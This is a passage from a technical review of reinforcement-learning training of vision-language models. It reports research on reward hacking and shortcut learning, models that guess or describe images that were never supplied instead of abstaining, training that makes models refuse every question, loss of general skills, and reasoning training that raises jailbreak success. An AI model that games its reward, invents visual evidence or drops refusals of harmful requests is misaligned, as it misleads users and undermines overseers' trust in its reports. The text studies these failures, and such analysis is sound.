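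Larger models hacked less under every reward, and R2 led to less hacking than R1 at every size. But under R1, even the 32B model scored worse than its supervised version on 54.9% of questions, and its average score fell by 0.64. Under R2, the average score rose at all four sizes, although 26.4% of the 32B model's responses got worse. Adding borderline requests to both training and testing raised the hacking rate, which reached 48.1% for the 2B model under R1.

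Yao and colleagues attribute the excess refusals to an imbalance in R1. Refusing a risky request earns 6 points more than answering it, while answering a harmless one earns only 3 more than refusing. But GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which largely cancels such differences in scale between questions. The imbalance matters more for borderline requests, where R1 always gives a refusal the higher score.

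For clear requests, R1's length penalty may be a better explanation. The reward subtracts 0.01 per word and adds 0.1 for any response over five words, so a vacuous six-word reply to a harmless request earns 1.54, while a helpful 100-word reply earns 0.60. Under the judge's instructions, generic replies count as hacking. R2 would reduce this problem because a response needs more words to match the reference.

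When the failure rate among newly rewarded responses is higher than the overall hacking rate, the researchers also take this as proof that RL creates failures. But the comparison doesn't account for whether the supervised model had already failed on the same questions, so it shows only that the reward favours hacked responses. The fall in the judge's scores is better evidence that training made the model worse.

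R3's result tentatively suggests that weak evidence checks may increase reward hacking. R3 produced more hacking than R2 at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 points, but each rate has a standard error of about 2 points. On chart questions, adding a reward for visual evidence that a judge model checked lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that whether rewards for visual evidence help depends on the verifier's reliability. However, the comparison varies the task as well as the verifier, and the same judge was used for both training rewards and the final grading.

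A separate stress test compared algorithms using a reward that gave 5 points to one exact refusal sentence and −1 to most other responses, whatever the request. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% for the 2B model to 45.5% for the 8B model.

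If one of eight responses contains the rewarded sentence and the others earn −1, that response's advantage is 2.6 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO. GRPO may therefore have been slower to learn the hack rather than more resistant to it, and longer training could have closed the gap.

### A penalty for ignoring the order of a video

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) tracks a shortcut as it develops. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about videos and compared its answers when the frames were in order with its answers when they were shuffled. The test has 640 five-option questions about the order of events. The visual-hacking score is the share of answers that stay the same when the frames are shuffled.

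With an ordinary reward for answer and format, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 for about 16 steps, then rose to about 0.91 over about 12 more. A second run with another random seed followed almost the same curve. A high score means that the order of the frames rarely affected the answer, and order already made no difference to three quarters of the answers at the start. The model could still have used the video, since the shuffled version shows every frame.

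Xu then subtracted a penalty λ from the reward whenever a correct answer stayed the same after the shuffling. At λ = 1, the final score fell to 0.67 and accuracy fell from 82% to 61%. At λ = 2, the score fell to 0.48 and accuracy to 55%. Xu suggests that the lost accuracy had mostly come from the shortcut, but the design of the reward could also explain the drop.

| Well-formatted answer | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
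|---|---|---|---|
| Right, changes when the frames are shuffled | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right, does not change | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With either penalty, a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a right one that doesn't depend on the order. If four of five responses are right but don't depend on the order, and the fifth is wrong, GRPO gives the wrong one an advantage of +2.0. The model can thus reduce the penalty by making mistakes, which would be a new form of reward hacking.

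Xu's averages make it possible to work out how often each outcome occurred, in percent of the questions.

| Penalty | Right, changes | Right, unchanged | Wrong, changes | Wrong, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 4 | 78 | 5 | 13 |
| λ = 1 | 14 | 47 | 19 | 20 |
| λ = 2 | 17 | 38 | 35 | 10 |

The strong penalty raised the share of right answers that depended on the order by 13 points, as Xu intended, but it also raised the share of wrong answers by 27 points. A penalty below 0.9 would give every right answer a higher reward than a wrong one, but Xu tested no value between 0 and 1.

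The shortcut was at least partly reversible. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the visual-hacking score climbed to about 0.89 and later fell to 0.67. To see whether timing matters, Xu also took the unpenalized model at three points in training and trained it for 50 more steps with λ = 1. The score ended at 0.60 when the penalty began before the sudden rise and at 0.74 to 0.78 when it began during the rise. It stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 when the penalty began afterwards.

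Xu concludes that a penalty works best before the shortcut forms. But the model trained with λ = 1 from the first step still learned the shortcut, so an early penalty did not reliably prevent it. Fifty steps may also be too few to undo an established shortcut, since the reversal at λ = 1 took place over a 150-step run. Each condition with a penalty was a single run on one model.

### Whether the reward or the data is at fault

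Wang and colleagues count guessing from language as reward hacking in their survey. They call it "perception bypass" and attribute it to rewards that check only the final answer and to the models' tendency to rely more on language than images.

The objection is that the program made no mistake. If a model guesses 45 degrees and the angle is 45 degrees, the answer should be marked correct, whereas a list full of absent objects should not get a high score. On this view, the fault lies with questions that a model can answer without looking. The best support comes from Ye and colleagues, who kept the reward fixed and changed what the model learned by changing the problems. They also tested Gemma-3, which they had not trained. Without the images, it kept about three quarters of its accuracy on free-answer questions from ViRL39K but scored zero on their own problems about named points.

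Experiments that change only the verifier suggest the opposite. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that a text model trained with a weaker verifier developed a widening gap between the reward it earned and the reward a stricter check would have given. *VLM-R1* also changed the reward formula while keeping the same images.

One way to assign the fault is to ask which change would fix the behaviour. Better images cannot stop a model from padding its list while the score ignores absent categories. Prompts that name only objects in the picture would not help either, because they would teach the model to box everything named. To prevent guessing, developers can change either the questions or the reward. They can write questions that need the image, as Ye and colleagues did, or reward the model only when it answers the same question correctly for two pictures with different answers. Ye and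 colleagues used such pairs for testing but rewarded each response separately in training.

It is reasonable to call guessing "reward hacking" when training was meant to improve perception, as long as readers don't take the term to mean that only a new reward can fix it. Developers can't detect the problem from the reward alone. Ye and colleagues' model earned nearly full reward even when captions let it answer without looking at the pictures. Without the captions, its training reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but its accuracy at finding targets in crowded pictures kept improving until step 75.

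## Answering when the image cannot settle the question

Abstention means declining to answer because the available evidence does not settle the question. For example, a model should abstain if it is shown a photograph of a shop from outside and asked how much the shop earned last year. An outcome reward does not encourage abstention, because it scores a lucky guess as highly as an answer based on the image.

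A question is unanswerable, rather than just hard, when no model could answer it from the image. A better model could read a street sign in tiny letters, but no model can read one outside the frame. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) also counts a question as unanswerable when the evidence supports several answers equally well. A model may sensibly abstain on a hard question too, but then the limit is its own ability rather than the image.

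Abstention also differs from refusing a harmful request, which a model could answer but shouldn't. Both can begin with "I can't answer that", so *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by whether the model cites missing evidence, safety or no clear reason. Hedging is different from abstention too, and *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with questions about videos, counts "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer because the model still commits to a direction.

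| Missing evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent image | The upload failed, and the model receives only the question. |
| Absent object | The question asks for the colour of a hat, but nobody in the picture wears one. |
| Degraded image | A blur covers the number that the question asks for. |
| Contradiction between text and image | A caption gives the amounts in dollars, but the chart gives them in euros. |

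*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) also instructs models to abstain when the critical detail is too small in the image, a borderline case between hard and unanswerable.

### Why the reward favours a guess

Under the usual outcome reward, a right answer earns 1 and anything else, including an abstention, earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, so a random choice among four options earns 0.25. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining.

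GRPO discourages abstaining when an abstention earns the same reward as a wrong answer. Suppose one of five responses is a lucky guess, three are wrong and one abstains. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.0. The abstention gets −0.5, the same as the wrong answers, so the update makes it less likely.

A penalty c for wrong answers changes the incentive if abstaining still earns 0. Answering then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

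p > c / (1 + c)

Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 0.5 for c = 1, or 0.75 for c = 3. In the group of five above, a penalty of 1 gives the abstention an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong answers −0.75, although the lucky guess still gets +1.75. The penalty has no effect if the program also deducts it for abstaining, because GRPO then computes the same advantages as before.

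To use such a threshold well, a model needs a realistic estimate of p. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and overconfident if fewer are. For text models, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to state calibrated probabilities and to abstain when they fall below a threshold that the user sets. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes a related method that rewards calibrated confidence as well as the answer.

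A squared penalty is one way to reward honest confidence. If the model states confidence q, the program subtracts (1 − q)² from the reward for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest at q = p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. The linear confidence term in Visual-RFT, by contrast, favoured full confidence for any box that was more likely right than wrong.

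*Making vision-language models confident only when they should be* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) reports that vision-language models trained with RL often express high confidence in wrong answers, especially when the image is corrupted or ambiguous. Its method adds two comparisons to RL, intended to make the model more confident in better reasoning than in worse reasoning on the same question, and less confident when the image is degraded. The paper reports higher accuracy and lower calibration error on six benchmarks. Lower confidence does not itself make a model abstain, so someone still has to choose the confidence level below which it should.

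### How rarely models abstain

Madhusudhan and colleagues measured abstention with MM-AQA, a test of 2,079 questions, 942 of them unanswerable. The full set has 553 questions from science and engineering subjects in MMMU and 1,526 from a test on long documents. To make a question unanswerable, the researchers applied one of 22 changes to the evidence it requires, such as masking part of a diagram, hiding a page or asking about a year that the document does not cover. Two vision-language models checked the results, and the researchers reviewed the cases where the models disagreed.

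The table compares a standard prompt, which allows abstaining without asking for it, with one that warns of consequences for wrong answers. Abstaining on an answerable question counts as an error.

| Model | Questions | Unanswerable, abstained: standard → warning | Answerable, correct: standard → warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MMMU | 1.2% → 41.7% | 60.7% → 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | MMMU | 4.9% → 37.2% | 68.3% → 61.8% |
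| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | MMMU | 4.0% → 18.2% | 50.0% → 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Documents | 17.0% → 71.2% | 67.3% → 64.6% |
| GPT-5 | Documents | 2.0% → 53.5% | 62.9% → 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Documents | 3.6% → 37.9% | 58.2% → 59.8% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning under the standard prompt hardly changed how often Claude abstained on the MMMU questions. When the researchers instead told it to reason about whether the evidence was available, it abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right. The focus of the reasoning evidently mattered more than step-by-step reasoning itself.

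The models could often recognize missing evidence when asked to look for it. A changed question passed the automatic check only if two models from the same families as the tested models both judged it unanswerable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found a similar gap on another test. Vision-language models that answered directly abstained on an average of 11.4% of unanswerable questions, even though their internal features distinguished these from answerable ones. The paper hypothesizes that instruction tuning and preference training mostly reward giving an answer.

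Madhusudhan and colleagues also had a second copy of the model check each answer and replace it with "I don't know" if the evidence seemed insufficient. For Claude, this raised abstention on unanswerable MMMU questions to 82.9% but lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 60.7% to 38.2%. The researchers stress that no system exceeded 65% on both measures, but this overstates the conflict between abstention and accuracy in at least one case. On documents, Claude with the warning abstained on 71.2% of unanswerable questions and answered 64.6% of answerable ones correctly. Its accuracy without the warning was only 67.3%, so most of its errors on answerable questions did not come from added caution.

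MM-AQA identifies abstentions by searching for set phrases, so it may count a response as an abstention even if it expresses doubt and then answers. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested abstention on spatial questions, some of which were unanswerable because an object was hidden. No model abstained with both precision and recall above 55%.

### Which gaps models notice

Abstention depended strongly on how the evidence was missing. These are Claude's rates with the warning and step-by-step reasoning.

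| Source | Change | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Question asks for something unavailable | 78.5% |
| MMMU | Contradiction or lost condition allows several answers | 45.8% |
| MMMU | Image blurred, darkened or covered | 43.3% |
| MMMU | Part of the image masked or cropped away | 26.2% |
| Documents | Evidence removed | 86.4% |
| Documents | Numbers or table columns altered | 71.4% |
| Documents | Question about a period outside the document | 64.8% |
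| Documents | Contradictory caption or swapped unit | 37.6% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues explain that models abstain when the gap is obvious but try to recover an answer when the input looks complete. A question's wording can reveal that it asks for something impossible, so the 78.5% is weak evidence that the model checked the image. Each MMMU category has only 48 to 80 questions, and the middle two rates are too close to rank.

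Contradictory text is also a problem for models trained with RL. Zhao and colleagues gave their five models an explicit option to abstain on questions with misleading captions or reasoning. Performance tended to fall, most sharply with misleading text. The researchers infer that the text misled the models rather than making them unsure. Some decline is expected whenever abstentions on answerable questions count as errors.

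### Describing images that were never supplied

A model should easily notice when the whole image is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models 200 questions that refer to an image, without including the image. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers call such a description a mirage.

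In medicine, a model could therefore give a diagnosis even when an image failed to upload. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to interpret five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Responses that named a disease outnumbered all those that reported normal findings or gave no diagnosis. The common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

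Benchmarks can reward this behaviour. Across six tests, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. A model that asked for the missing image would have scored zero. These ratios do not correct for guessing. GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% on MMMU-Pro with images and 47.9% without, a ratio of 0.63. Subtracting the 25% expected from random guessing among four options from both scores lowers the ratio to 0.45.

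When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of 30 subjects. They suggest that a model acting as if it had an image uses cues in the question that it does not use when guessing openly. They did not identify the mechanism, and an instruction to guess may also make the model reason less carefully.

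The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without seeing the image, which cut about three quarters of each test. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a test on microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter probably leaves many questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, so the new score does not measure visual ability alone.

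### Instructions and post-training

Suresh and colleagues tested how easily abstention can change on a fixed set of 900 unanswerable questions from the MoHoBench test. The instruction in the table told the model to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence. The preference methods DPO, ORPO and SimPO train on pairs of better and worse responses.

| Condition | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
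|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Instruction before the question | 40.9% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Instruction after the question | 33.3% | 57.3% | 79.9% |
| Supervised training | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% |

These rates include refusals of every kind. An instruction to refuse only harmful requests changed them much less, by −2.3 to +13.2 points.

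Supervised training and ORPO raised refusal more than the instruction did in all three models, while DPO did so only in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and SimPO in none. After ORPO, however, up to 33.2% of InternVL3-2B's responses combined refusal with an attempt to answer. The trained models never refused to describe an image, and their MMMU accuracy did not change significantly. But a request for a description is easy to tell apart from a MoHoBench question, so answerable questions in the MoHoBench style would better test whether the models had learned to check the evidence or just to refuse that type of question.

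Telling a model to abstain when uncertain can work if the model knows the subject. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that this instruction made models much more reliable on natural photographs. It failed for classifying the shapes of galaxies, where the models lacked the specialist knowledge to judge their own uncertainty.

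### Whether reasoning RL makes abstention rarer

None of these studies compares abstention in the same vision-language model before and after reasoning RL. The incentive favours guessing, but how much this training changes abstention in practice is unknown.

Comparisons of related models disagree. *VirtueBench* (2026), which uses long videos, found that thinking versions usually declined unanswerable questions more often than their non-thinking counterparts, though Qwen3-VL-32B was an exception. The paper attributes the difference to RL, but the paired models can differ in other training. Models such as Qwen3-VL also refused notably less often when they were not explicitly instructed to be honest.

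For text models, by contrast, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than their instruction-tuned versions. Madhusudhan and colleagues say their results support a similar earlier finding, but their experiments varied prompts and systems, not training.

### Training models to abstain

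Rewarding abstention can train a model to refuse every question. Suppose half of the training questions are unanswerable, the model gets 60% of the others right, and each correct answer or correct abstention earns 1. If the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart, always abstaining earns an average of 0.5 per question, while always answering earns only 0.3.

In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang argue that a text model should explain what information is missing rather than give a stock refusal, and they design a verifiable reward based on this. *Knowing What Not to Answer* checks for blanket refusal by pairing problematic visual questions with fully answerable ones. Supervised training followed by GRPO substantially improved how small vision-language models handled the problematic questions, while largely preserving their performance on the answerable ones.

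The drawback of caution is clearest in a method that uses no RL. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, left a trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B unchanged and added a probe that uses the model's first output token to estimate whether a question is answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, a program replaces the model's answer with "none of the above", an option shown with every question. Zhang set the threshold on separate images to limit how many correct answers would be lost. The evaluation had 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions.

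| Method | Correct abstention | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.6% | – | – |
| Probe, limit of 0% | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Probe, limit of 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Probe, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| Supervised abstention training | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

On a separate set of diagrams, the model given supervised abstention training abstained correctly 4.9 points more often than the probe with a 0.5% limit. It also corrected five answers and lost four. The probe lost none, but it can't correct answers.

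The best threshold also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. They made up almost half of Zhang's evaluation. If only 5% of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, moving from the 0.5% limit to the default threshold would add about 9 correct abstentions but lose about 49 right answers.

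## Loss of other skills after training on visual math

A model trained on visual mathematics may get worse at things the training did not cover, such as reading a receipt, finding an object or describing a photograph. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or a regression of general skills. The training reward doesn't measure this loss because it is computed only on the training problems. For example, localization got worse in Ye and colleagues' long geometry runs. Training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

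A lower score can have two causes. The model may have lost the skill, so that it can't read a receipt however the question is worded. Or it may have picked up a habit that hides the skill, such as reasoning at length when the user wants a one-line caption, or putting the answer somewhere the scoring program doesn't check. A different prompt or a little more training may undo a habit, but the model has to relearn a lost skill.

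### Captions that turn into counts

Some of the best evidence for changed habits comes from supervised training. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained the open model LLaVA-OneVision on five tasks in a row: naming birds, counting, medical questions, reading text and reading clocks. After each task, they measured the model's average score on eight general tests that were not part of the training. When they updated the whole model, training on counting lowered this average from 0.76 to 0.63. Training on medical questions then raised it to 0.74, without any practice on the eight tests.

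The researchers also asked the models for captions. After the counting stage, one model described a picture of knitted boots with "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." It still recognized the boots and their colours, but it treated the request as a counting question. The probability of number words in captions rose during training on counting and fell again after the medical questions. Across models and training steps, this probability had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the loss on the general tests.

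Later training brought the average back up to 0.74 rather than 0.76, possibly because the model learned another habit from the medical questions. The final loss also depended on which parts of the model the researchers updated, as these averages over three task orders show.

| Updated part | Gain on each task after training on it | Change on general tests after all five |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | −27.4 |
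| Language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Attention layers of the language model | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Feed-forward layers, output matrix frozen | +30.5 | −2.1 |

Zhu and colleagues explain that attention mainly selects and combines information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward layers have more influence on which word comes next. Freezing the output matrix of those layers limits how much training changes the model's word choice. The researchers did not test whether this also works in reinforcement learning.

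### Why reinforcement learning might forget less

Several studies from 2025 reported that RL damages existing skills less than supervised training does. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists work by Lai and colleagues, Howard Chen and colleagues, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal. It also cites Jin and colleagues, who found that RL can restore some abilities that supervised training had weakened.

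One explanation is that in RL the model learns from its own responses. Suppose a written-out solution contains a word that the model has only a 0.001 probability of choosing at that point. Supervised training raises this probability each time it uses the example. GRPO can reinforce the word only if the model samples it, and the chance of that in a group of eight responses is about 0.8%. RL therefore tends to keep the model's behaviour closer to where it started than supervised training does. According to Zhu and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting increases with the KL divergence between the original and the trained model.

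### Five recent tasks in a row

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier tests understated forgetting. Lai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on datasets published two to seven years before the model, which it may have seen in pretraining. Another earlier study used only jigsaw puzzles.

Their benchmark, MRCL (Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning), has five tasks published between May and October 2025: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They selected tasks on which the untrained model scored low and gave the correct answers a low probability. A model trains on the tasks one after another. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B, including its average across eleven scores from tests outside the sequence. The researchers developed CPO themselves.

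| Training | MRCL, right after each task | MRCL, after all five | Loss | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.45 | – | 59.50 |
| Supervised | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 | 44.89 |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 | 53.09 |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 | – |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.14 | 50.90 |
| CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 | 2.41 | 64.30 |

These results show that RL can cause forgetting, and support the claim that it causes less than supervised training does. In navigation, the model trained with GRPO scored 15.3, below the untrained model's 20.8. But GRPO lost about half as much as supervised training on the five tasks, and less than half as much on the outside tests.

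The losses outside the sequence were uneven. After GRPO, the score on MathVista rose from 56.9 to 65.1, but scores fell from 82.9 to 70.1 on counting, from 71.6 to 53.7 on descriptive questions about charts, and from 68.2 to 47.6 on RealWorldQA. Supervised training lowered the RealWorldQA score less, to 51.2.

The trained models may have scored lower on RealWorldQA partly because they learned to avoid short answers. The reward in this study subtracted 0.5 from any response of fewer than 20 words, but many general tests expect short answers. CPO improved document reading from 65.0 to 75.9, but its RealWorldQA score also fell, to 49.4. Asking the trained models the same questions with a different prompt would help distinguish a lost skill from a tendency to avoid short answers.

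### Which skills fell after reasoning training

MRCL tests a sequence of different tasks, whereas a typical visual reasoning model is trained with RL on one collection of reasoning problems. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, studied this case by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B without a drift penalty for 500 steps on ThinkLite-VL-70k, a set of mathematics, chart and photograph questions. In other runs, they mixed in general data, a technique called replay. One mixture gave all training objectives equal weight, while their method, RECAP, adjusts the weights during training.

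| Test | Untrained | Reasoning only | Replay, equal weights | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (finding a described object) | 65.13 | 57.58 | 65.18 | 67.24 |
| OCRBench v2 (reading text) | 39.49 | 38.55 | 38.06 | 39.72 |
| MMBench (general perception) | 71.82 | 77.84 | 75.34 | 78.52 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 50.82 | 62.45 | 54.05 | 61.97 |
| MathVerse | 26.29 | 40.74 | 36.07 | 40.83 |

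Reasoning-only training lowered the LISA score by 7.6 points and the text reading score by 0.9, but raised all seven other scores, including those on general perception. This loss is much narrower than implied by the paper's claim that reasoning training consistently weakens general capabilities.

Chart reading did not generally decline either. Phan and colleagues tested six public reasoning models with 3 billion parameters on ChartQA. Five scored above the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which reached 43.9, and the sixth scored 3.3.

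A score that low may reflect unreadable answers rather than an inability to read charts. Vision-R1 scored 0 on AI2D, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing should earn some points. On ScienceQA, also multiple choice, the 3B model scored 6.2 before RL and 64.9 after RL with equal weights. Some of the reported gains and losses may therefore come from changes in how the models format their answers.

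### Replay with changing weights

RECAP's replay data consisted of object descriptions with boxes, which used an intersection-over-union reward, and text-reading examples, which used ordinary supervised training. For each objective, the program compares the average loss over the latest ten steps with the average over the ten steps before:

c = previous average / latest average

i = standard deviation over the 20 steps / (previous average + latest average)

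weight = K · exp((c + i) / 5) / Σ exp((c + i) / 5)

K is the number of objectives, so the weights average 1. An objective gets more weight if its loss is still falling or fluctuates a lot. The format reward soon levels off with c near 1 and i near 0, and its weight then drops.

The differences in weight are usually small. Late in training, i was about 0.3 for answer accuracy, which makes its weight only about 6% higher than that of a steady objective with c = 1. The formula also does little to help a skill that is getting worse. If the loss on boxes rises from 0.4 to 0.5, c is 0.8, so boxes usually get slightly less weight than an objective that has levelled off.

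Most of the protection for localization comes from replay itself, since replay with equal weights already kept the LISA score at its original level. Equal weights did not protect text reading, where the score was slightly lower than after reasoning-only training. RECAP scored higher than equal weights on all nine tests, with the largest gain, 7.9 points, on VizWiz. This is a surprisingly large effect for such small differences in weight, and it needs to be confirmed in repeated runs.

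### One problem against a family of others

In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example of interference within mathematics. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on one problem at a time, with 16 sampled responses per step and no drift penalty. The number of correct responses to the first problem rose from 6 out of 16 to 16, fell to 8 during training on a second problem, and was 11 after training on a third.

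The researchers then retrained the model on the first problem. They also tracked its performance on four related problems that it had answered correctly every time, including the second and third, and on a development set of 192 other questions.

| Step | Retrained problem | Four related problems | Development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11/16 | 64/64 | 78.1 |
| 25 | 10/16 | 22/64 | 74.0 |
| 125 | 16/16 | 24/64 | 71.9 |
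| 200 | 16/16 | 23/64 | 75.0 |

Performance on the related problems had already collapsed by step 25, before the model had improved at all on the retrained problem, so the loss was not simply a side effect of learning that problem better. Performance on broader mathematics tests fell less, with the average of two full tests dropping from 80.2 to 78.5.

The effect also varied with the model. The 2B version's success rate on the first problem stayed at 16 out of 16 throughout training on the next two. In the 4B version, training on the second problem lowered the success rate on that problem from 10 out of 16 to 0. Ordinary training mixes thousands of problems, so updates from one are less likely to dominate. Cui and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore performance on the four related problems, so the collapse could be a lasting loss or a reversible change in how the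 model approaches them.

### What the drift penalty can prevent

GRPO's optional drift penalty applies only to responses to the current training questions. If those questions are all geometry problems, it does not penalize changes in how the model writes captions unless the same changes appear in its geometry answers.

Luo and colleagues show mathematically that the divergence on the old task's questions is what limits forgetting:

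change in average reward on the old task ≤ B · √(H · KL / 2)

B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token on the old questions, measured along responses written by the old model. With B = 1 and H = 500, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires a divergence of no more than 0.00004 per token. This limit is very cautious, since a model can drift much further without forgetting anything. However, a small divergence on new questions does not limit the loss on old ones.

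The penalty can still help in practice. Luo and colleagues' 4B model ended 3.7 points higher with it and scored only 0.7 points lower right after each task. They nevertheless conclude that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting, because it brought no consistent gain across three model sizes. The earlier studies they summarize also disagree with one another. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's lower forgetting partly to the penalty, while Lai and colleagues and Howard Chen and colleagues find that it matters little.

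Zhu and colleagues used a similar penalty in supervised training and largely preserved the general scores, even though they applied it only to the counting data. This probably worked because the preference for number words affected all of the model's output, including its answers to the counting questions. A loss of skill limited to reading receipts would be harder to prevent this way.

When combined with replay, the penalty also applies to the replayed tasks. When Phan and colleagues added it to their equal-weight mixture, the text-reading score rose from 38.1 to 39.6, matching the untrained model. The MathVision score fell from 22.1 to 18.4 because the penalty also restricts changes that would improve reasoning.

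CPO (Continual Policy Optimization) is meant for cases where the old data is no longer available. After each task, it identifies the parameters that changed most and penalizes later changes to them, on the assumption that they matter most for that task. Protecting these parameters gave a final MRCL average of 67.3, compared with 56.2 for protecting a random set of the same size. But no parameters are protected until the first task is finished, so CPO would not preserve a model's general skills during a single run on visual mathematics.

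## Effects on refusal of harmful requests

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before they train it to reason. Refusal is then one more skill that reasoning training can weaken. Researchers measure the damage by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response:

attack success rate = harmful responses / harmful requests

Some tests use plain harmful requests, and others use jailbreaks, which disguise a request so that the model doesn't refuse it. In a vision-language model, the image can be part of the disguise. A language model usually judges which responses are harmful.

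### Three separate failures

A model can give a harmful final answer, write harmful content in its visible reasoning, or overlook a danger that the image reveals. Harmful reasoning counts as a failure even if the final answer is a refusal, because users of open models can read it. A model can overlook a danger even when the user means no harm. In one test item, the user asks for a slogan for a challenge to eat all the hamburgers in a picture in 24 hours, and the danger is apparent only from the image, which shows a huge pile of them.

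The attack success rate depends on whether it counts harmful reasoning as well as harmful answers. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored the two separately on FigStep, a jailbreak test with 500 requests. R1-Onevision gave harmful answers to 72.2% of the requests. Counting responses that were harmful only in their reasoning raises the rate to 86.4%. For 29.4% of the requests, the reasoning was safe but the answer was harmful, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss these failures.

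### Public reasoning models and their base models

In *SafeMLRM*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five reasoning models with their base models. GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 0 (harmless) to 5, and they counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a successful attack. The average success rate was 28.22% for the base models and 59.52% for the reasoning models, an increase of 31.30 percentage points. For final answers alone, the increase was 25.89 points, so harmful content in the reasoning explains only a small part of the difference. The success rate rose by 40.06 points for models built on Qwen2.5-VL but fell by 4.8 points for Mulberry-Llama.

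The table shows the average harmfulness rating over ten categories of request in MM-SafetyBench. "Supervised" means training on written-out reasoning without RL.

| Reasoning model | Training | Plain requests: base → reasoning | Jailbreaks: base → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | Cold start, then RL | 1.5 → 3.6 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
| MM-Eureka-Qwen | RL | 1.5 → 3.2 | 3.6 → 3.9 |
| Mulberry-Qwen2-VL | Supervised | 1.2 → 3.3 | 3.9 → 4.3 |
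| Mulberry-LLaVA | Supervised | 1.7 → 3.4 | 3.8 → 3.7 |
| Mulberry-Llama | Supervised | 2.3 → 2.0 | 2.5 → 3.4 |

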